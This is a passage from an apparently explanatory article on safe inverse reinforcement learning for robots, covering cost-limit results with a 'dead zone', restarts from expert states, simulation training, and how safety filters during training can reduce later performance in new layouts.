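| Task | Limit | Standard model | With dead zone | Constraint known in advance |
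|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The dead zone brought the average cost below the limit on all three tasks. However, the designer has to choose its starting size, and setting δ too high made the policy overcautious.

This method gives the learner better information about danger but does not make its exploration safe. People label some of the trajectories after the policy has collected them, so a violation may happen before anyone sees it. When the researchers used only labels collected in advance, the average cost was 22.7 on the first task and 37.5 on the second, both above their limits. The researchers also assume that people's feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies.

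### Starting from the expert's states

A learner can make fewer risky rollouts by starting some rollouts partway along a demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such restarts to speed up policy training inside IRL.

Suppose a route has ten junctions with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices leads to the goal. A robot that chooses at random from the start needs 1,024 attempts on average. If it can start at the expert's last junction, it needs about two attempts to learn the right turn there. It can then move its starting point back one junction at a time, learning the whole route in about 20 attempts.

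Related methods use expert data to reduce the search. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's moves to the learner's stored experience, so the learner can learn which states are valuable without finding them itself. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses techniques from offline learning to keep the policy close to the expert's states.

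None of these methods prevents a violation. The robot still tries wrong turns, and any of them could lead to the lift shaft. Restarts also require putting the system into any chosen state, which the 2023 paper describes as possible in many simulators but not clearly possible in the real world. For example, it is hard to place a real car in the middle of a bend at 20 m/s.

### Practising in simulation

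A robot's worst mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but the simulator is a form of prior knowledge and can be wrong. If it has solid floor where the real building has a shaft, the policy may learn to cross that spot and will then do the same in the real building.

Smaller errors also matter because they build up over time, so Emam and colleagues use only short rollouts in their learned model. Developers can vary the simulator's physics during training, as CBF-RL did with random disturbances, so that the policy does not depend on one exact version of the world. This prepares the policy for variations the developers included, such as a slippery floor, but not for hazards missing from the simulator.

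After training in simulation, a policy may also need to learn on the real machine. The car in the discriminative barrier work ran without further training, but the peg-inserting arm that Cho and colleagues used needed more practice on the real robot. A filter or a cautious starting region is most useful during this further training, when the policy is already competent but its mistakes now have real consequences.

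### The cost of staying close to the demonstrations

Protection during training can make a robot less useful later. Emam and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot among obstacles with a filter, then tested it in 200 new layouts. It reached the goal in 17% of them, compared with 81% for a robot trained without obstacles or a filter.

The filter had kept turning the robot away from the training obstacles, so the learner gave the places around them a low value. In new layouts, the robot still avoided those places, even when they were open floor. The researchers fixed this by ignoring the filter's later interventions when estimating future reward. The filter still corrected every action the robot took, so training was just as safe, and the robot reached the goal in 63% of the new layouts. The same change raised a simulated quadcopter's success rate from 52% to 69%.

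Much of the lost performance therefore came from how the learner interpreted its corrections, and better training recovered it without extra risk, but training cannot recover what the robot would have learned in places it never entered. In the Mars test, SafeMDP left some safe moves near the crater unclassified because it had too little data to approve them. More measurements from safe ground could have classified them, but no number of measurements around the panel will help if its surroundings look the same in both buildings.

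A designer who accepts some risk can let the robot try crossing the panel. Suppose that in a new task, crossing would save one minute on each of 1,000 trips, and a fall would be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. Crossing is worthwhile on average if the chance of a shaft is below 1 in 11. The demonstrations cannot supply that probability because they are the same whether or not the shaft exists. The designer has to get it from elsewhere, such as the building's plans or an inspection of the floor.
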